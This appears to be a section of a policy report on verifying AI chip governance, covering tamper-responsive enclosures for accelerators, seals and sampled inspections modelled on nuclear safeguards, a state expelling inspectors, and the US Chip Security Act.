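The clearest difference between an AI accelerator and a bank's security module is heat. IBM lists a maximum of about 23 watts for its 4769 card, while one Nvidia B200 accelerator can give off 1,200 watts, roughly fifty times as much. An enclosure wall between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. A wall outside the cooler would need openings for air or liquid, and an attacker might get in through any of them.

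Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal foam. The foam leaves no straight path for a tool, and a radio sensor could monitor its shape. A liquid-cooled enclosure could avoid coolant openings by keeping its own coolant in a closed loop and passing the heat through the wall to a second loop outside, but the extra step makes cooling less effective. Neither radio experiment included liquid cooling, which the densest AI servers now require.

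Accelerators also fail and need replacing. If each had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year (an invented figure), a sealed rack of 72 would have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of getting through the year without a failure. The operator could seal spare accelerators inside and use software to work around the failed ones. This is easier in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, where all the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid of chips, where each chip passes data to its neighbours. Otherwise a trusted technician has to open the enclosure, and an attacker could disguise tampering as maintenance.

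False alarms may be the hardest problem, since each one would permanently disable an accelerator. Bank security modules already have this problem. IBM allows shipping temperatures down to −34°C, but an aircraft hold can reach −40°C. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that arrived dead.

Suppose 100,000 accelerators each have a radio sensor that takes four measurements a second, the speed of Staat and colleagues' laboratory instrument. Together they would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> measurements a year. To lose no more than 1 per cent of the accelerators annually, the sensors can raise at most one false alarm in 13 billion measurements. With the fan running and the original threshold, Shaygan Tabar and colleagues' best setting gave one false alarm in about forty. The designer could require several suspicious measurements in a row before an alarm, but this would give an attacker more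 time, and a moving fan or a warm afternoon can also disturb many measurements in a row. A test of one server cannot establish a rate this low, because ten days of continuous testing would yield only about 3.5 million measurements.

A battery has to keep the sensors running whenever the accelerator is unplugged. If it goes flat, the module can no longer detect whether it has been opened and must act as if it has. Makers of bank modules put the battery where a technician can replace it without breaching the protected core. The 4770, a level 4 module, holds its battery on a separate card (IBM, 2023).

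A flat battery is more serious when the response to tampering is permanent disablement. The enclosure must disable the accelerator while it still has enough energy, because otherwise an owner could wait for the battery to run out and then open the enclosure without triggering the response. An accelerator forgotten in a warehouse would therefore have to disable itself when its battery ran low.

### Prototypes and vendors' claims

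The public evidence on enclosures for AI accelerators comes almost entirely from people developing them. TamperSec claims that its enclosure "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips" and stops attackers from stealing AI models or disabling governance mechanisms. The claim comes from a job advertisement by Jonathan H, the TamperSec employee who estimated that editing a chip would cost less than $1,000. The company appears not to have published a price, test results or an independent assessment.

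Another team, listed in the technology directory PL Network, says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, with philanthropic funding. The team's listing includes no performance figures. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors an accelerator's power use, but it tests only the measurement, not a sealed enclosure.

Without prices, the best guide is what buyers might accept. Petrie and Aarne guess that data centres would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations, and 20 per cent with strong political support. For a $30,000 accelerator, those increases would be $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000 respectively. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data centres would take two to ten person-years, but give no such estimate for an enclosure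 that disables the chip.

They also expect companies to develop tamper-resistant enclosures to keep thieves from stealing AI models. That work would help with cooling and sensing, but a company protecting its own models wants to keep outsiders out and is willing to open the enclosure itself. A governance enclosure has to keep out the company or state that owns it. Commercial sales would therefore be little evidence that an enclosure is secure against its owner.

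An independent laboratory could learn a good deal by buying twenty sealed accelerators, trying to remove them from their enclosures in working order, and recording how long each attempt took and how many accelerators were destroyed. Nobody seems to have published such a test. At $30,000 each, the accelerators would cost $600,000, and the enclosures and labour would be extra.

### One boundary or many circuits

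An enclosure has two advantages over the thousands of on-die licence checks in Petrie's off-switch design. It can protect accelerators that owners already have, if someone trustworthy installs it. It also keeps attackers away from the power supply, clock and circuit board, which they might otherwise use to defeat every on-die circuit at once.

A sealed enclosure can offer little protection once it is breached. If the guarantee processor is a separate part on the board, an owner who gets inside the enclosure without triggering its tamper response can remove the processor with ordinary tools. One well-developed method of entry might then work on every enclosure of the same design. With on-die circuits, the owner would still have to make hundreds or thousands of ion-beam edits on each chip.

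The two defences have few weaknesses in common, so combining them is attractive. The owner would have to pay to breach the enclosure and then to edit the die, and the overall success rate would be the product of the rates for the two steps. If 80 per cent of breaches succeeded and 37 per cent of chips survived the edits, only about 30 per cent of chips would survive both steps.

Even on an H100, an enclosure around the server tray would strengthen firmware licensing by blocking access to the exposed parts of the circuit board. A software flaw would still defeat the scheme, as one did on the IBM 4758.

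Combining the enclosure with on-die circuits could also avoid self-destruction. The licensing authority could renew an accelerator's licence only after receiving a fresh signed report that its enclosure is intact. After an intrusion, the enclosure would erase its signing key, the reports would stop, and the on-die circuits would halt the chip when its current allowance ran out. A false alarm would then interrupt computing rather than destroy a $30,000 accelerator, because an inspector could examine the machine, reseal it and load a new key. The designer could therefore make the alarms much more sensitive.

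For this to work, the licence requests in Petrie's main design would have to identify the chip, so that an owner could not use an intact accelerator's licences on an opened one. The arrangement is also somewhat weaker against a state that openly defies the authority, because the opened chip survives and the state can take its time editing it. Permanent disablement would work better against such a state, if the enclosure could be made reliable enough to trust with it.

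## Seals, inspections and sample audits against a state that opens its own chips

An enclosure that disables its accelerator when someone breaks in has to go years without a false alarm. Ansari's standard of tamper-evident assurance is less demanding, because an attack only has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The idea comes from nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) checks that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The agency can't physically stop a government from taking plutonium out of its own store, but it tries to ensure that other countries would find out in time to respond.

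### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards start with accounting. The operator of a nuclear plant declares what it holds, and inspectors check the declaration by calculating the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the result is almost never exactly zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks in the pipes. A patient thief could hide small losses within those errors.

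Chips are easier to account for because they come in whole units, so the number missing should be exactly zero. Ansari discusses a registry that would give every advanced chip an identifier and track it from the factory to its destruction. Fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so a registry would have few starting points to cover. An accelerator like the H100 can prove its identity by signing a fresh message with its own key, but this proof is unreliable if the owner has extracted the key and put it in another machine.

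Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. A seal should show that somebody has opened a container, though it does not keep anyone out. The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire. The agency photographs random marks inside the cap before issuing it. Inspectors later cut the seal off and send it to headquarters, where staff compare the marks with the photograph. Other seals use a loop of optical fibre, which inspectors can check in place, and electronic versions record when someone opened the loop. The agency's cameras sit in tamper-indicating housings, and newer models sign their pictures so that nobody can substitute others.

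A video call in which the owner holds the camera is much weaker evidence than an in-person inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that owners could stage remote inspections or fake them with AI-generated video.

### Seals in vulnerability tests

Seals have a poor record in published tests. Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory reported in 1997 that they had defeated all 94 kinds they studied, using quick, cheap, low-tech methods. Defeating a seal means opening it and then repairing or replacing it so that the usual inspection finds nothing wrong. Some of the seals were electronic, many were used in critical applications, and their price was a poor predictor of their security. By 2003 Johnston's team had examined more than 200 kinds and still warned that people trusted seals too much.

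Procedures for using seals can be as weak as the seals themselves. In a 2011 case study, the Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel described defeating the seals that were supposed to protect the chips holding the vote-counting program in New Jersey's voting machines. He concluded that the state's procedures for using seals were not effective at all. Johnston and Garcia were more hopeful, and thought small, cheap changes to a seal or to how people used it would often improve it greatly.

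A state trying to unlock thousands of accelerators would have to defeat many seals. If one seal protects a server with eight accelerators, reaching 10,000 accelerators means defeating 1,250 seals. If each has a 1 per cent chance of showing signs of tampering and inspectors check them all, the chance that none does is

0.99<sup>1250</sup> ≈ 0.000004.

But that holds only if the mistakes are independent. A state can buy or copy the same kind of seal and practise on it for years, and a method that leaves no visible trace on one seal may leave none on the other 1,249. Using several kinds of seal would force the state to perfect several methods.

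### What inspectors could look for

A broken seal is only one possible sign of tampering. Most of the other checks also leave the accelerator working.

| Sign of tampering | Check | Effect on the chip | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing unit | Count the chips and ask each to sign a fresh message | None | Undeclared chips, or a copied signing key |
| Broken seal | Compare the seal with its reference record | None | A good repair or counterfeit |
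| Reworked package | X-ray the solder joints and compare the lid and glue with untouched samples | None | Careful rework |
| Disabled licence check | Withhold the licence and see whether the chip stops | None | A bypass the owner can switch off |
| Ion-beam work on the back of the die | Remove the cooler and examine the silicon under a microscope | Some risk of damage | A well-hidden repair, or an edit from the front |
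| Changed wiring inside the die | Remove the layers one by one and image them | Destroys it | Small changes that the images do not show |

Withholding the licence is probably the best first test. It tests for the effect the owner wants, so the inspector does not have to find a cut a few hundred nanometres wide. It takes only some computing time, and inspectors could try it on every chip in a building. For a usage counter, they could run a known workload and check whether the count rises by the right amount.

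An owner who expects the test could remove a bypass circuit from the board, so Petrie wants unannounced visits. These would not help against an edit to the die that takes effect only when someone applies a voltage to a spare pin, though such an edit would be harder to make than a single cut.

Imaging the die could reveal an edit to the chip's circuitry, but is far too slow for routine use. At the speed the Bochum team achieved on its 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would take about 1,000 years to photograph a single layer of 300 H100s. Inspectors with the design files could limit the search to the licensing circuit and the route of its signal. The 300 accelerators would still cost $9 million at $30,000 each, though that is small compared with the value of a large stock of chips.

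Ansari rates ordinary on-site inspection as possible today. Ansari also cites a proposed scale of assurance for AI audits, whose top level adds destructive tests of sampled hardware, short-notice visits and continuous monitoring. The researchers who proposed the scale think its highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### How many chips to check

Suppose an owner has altered a fraction *f* of a large stock. Inspectors choose *n* chips at random, and each check recognises an altered chip with probability *s*. The chance that they find at least one is

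1 − (1 − *fs*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and the check never misses, checking 300 chips has a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one altered chip. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000.

| Share of chips altered | Chance that a check recognises an altered chip | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
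|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 14% | 5,990 |

A state with more declared chips can more easily hide the same number of altered ones. The 10,000 unlocked chips that Petrie wants to prevent would be 1 per cent of a stock of a million, and 300 good checks would probably find at least one. In a stock of ten million they would be 0.1 per cent, so inspectors would need about 3,000 checks.

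False alarms complicate inspection. If one sound chip in a hundred looks suspicious, inspectors who check 300 chips will suspect about three even in an honest country. They could use the destructive test only on those three, which would cost about $90,000 in accelerators instead of $9 million for all 300.

### Chips outside the sample

Random checks cannot detect altered chips that are not on the inspectors' list. Suppose a state has 100,000 declared accelerators, alters 1,000 of them and moves 900 of the altered chips to a secret site. That leaves 100 altered chips among the remaining 99,100, and the chance that 300 random checks find at least one altered chip falls from 95 to 26 per cent. A full count would show that 900 chips were missing, and the state would have to explain why.

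A state could pass off the chips it opens as ordinary failures. If 5 per cent of accelerators fail each year (an invented figure), the owner of 100,000 would lose about 5,000 and could report another 900 as broken without attracting much attention. A treaty should therefore require owners to hand over failed chips, and inspectors should confirm that each is the chip its owner claims and that it no longer works.

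Smuggled chips are a bigger problem because they were never on the owner's list. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A registry that began at the factory would at least show that chips had disappeared. To find them, Ansari suggests looking for undeclared data centres through their electricity use or their heat in infrared images. However, Ansari notes that nobody has published how often power monitoring misclassifies other computing as AI training.

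Sampling is also unlikely to catch a state that is only practising. If the state alters 20 chips out of 100,000 to perfect an ion-beam edit, checking 300 chips has about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The state could also destroy the altered chips and report them as failures. Seals, inspections and audits can therefore work reasonably well against secret large-scale alteration, provided inspectors can trust the inventory, but they do little to stop a state from learning how to alter its chips.

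### When a state expels the inspectors

Safeguards can reveal almost at once that a state has openly broken the rules, but they may not stop it, as North Korea showed. In December 2002 it removed the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, restarted its reactor soon afterwards and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

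A state could do the same with AI chips. If the treaty relied only on usage counters, the state would lose no computing power on the day it expelled the inspectors. The counters would keep running, but nobody outside the state would see the totals. Licences would at least stop the chips when their allowances ran out, within about a day if they were renewed daily. The state would then have to unlock the chips to keep using them.

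That delay depends on how much work each chip still needs. Suppose the state already knows how to make the edit and wants to edit 10,000 accelerators, with 100 ion-beam instruments running day and night and 100 technicians who each prepare one chip a day.

| Edits per chip | Time per edit | Time to process 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 100 working days, nearly all for preparation |
| 100 | 1 hour | 14 months |
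| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 23 months |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 11 years |

These times don't account for broken chips. The delay is also less useful than they suggest, because unlocked chips would return to service gradually, with half running by the midpoint. A state could shorten the delay by buying more instruments before it expelled inspectors, and a firmware bypass or a weakness that opened all the licensing circuits at once could reduce it to days. However, preparing a chip for a thousand scattered edits would take much longer than a day.

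Chips also become less useful during a delay. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that an accelerator generation stops being useful for leading AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a newer one is launched. A delay of 11 years would outlast that period, but the other delays in the table would not. Petrie and Aarne add that old chips would stay useful longer if growth in computing power slowed, which a treaty restricting new chips could cause.

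The delay helps only if other countries act while the defector's chips are locked. They might impose sanctions, negotiate or resume their own AI work. The IAEA plans its inspections around a similar interval, the time a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into a weapon component. It estimates about a week for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and it inspects the most readily usable material most often. A chip treaty would need similar estimates of how long a state would take to unlock its accelerators.

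### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which may soon become US law, includes on-site audits of exported AI chips. It is meant to catch smuggling and has no connection to a treaty, but it raises some of the same questions about inspections and tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

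The committee's text would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Instead of a circuit, the mechanism could be "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination, or location checking by software or firmware. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, so an owner could remove incriminating equipment before the auditors came. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound. The Commerce Department could still require surprise visits in its regulations.

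The March text requires a rule that makes companies report to the department when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. Companies would also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable, spoof or circumvent the mechanism. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a weaker version in June as an amendment to the House defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) provides only that the rule "may include" this reporting duty. It also states that nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so the bill would not bring about Petrie's off-switch.

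An audit under the Act could also miss an altered chip, because its purpose is to confirm that chips are where they should be, and an accelerator with a cut wire can still be in the right place. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the department will need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million over 2026 to 2031. It lists their work as writing rules, processing licence applications, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, and does not mention inspecting chips.

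Inspections may not be the department's first choice. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare inspections with location checks, which time a signal between a chip and trusted servers. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location checks did, Tavenner reports. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Georgetown researchers still want some inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. Inspections would matter more against a state that could extract a chip's key and have another computer answer from the approved location.

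The bill is now close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include the bill along with two other chip bills. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott's approval as the last one needed and says negotiators could release the package that week. Until they do, it is unclear whether the bill would require companies to report tampering or only allow the department to require it.

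Huizenga's version would also require the department to study ways to prevent tampering and report to Congress within two years. The department would have to estimate the cost of defeating those protections at scale, the figure most lacking in public evidence about AI chips. The main report would be unclassified, but the department could put the estimate in a classified annex.
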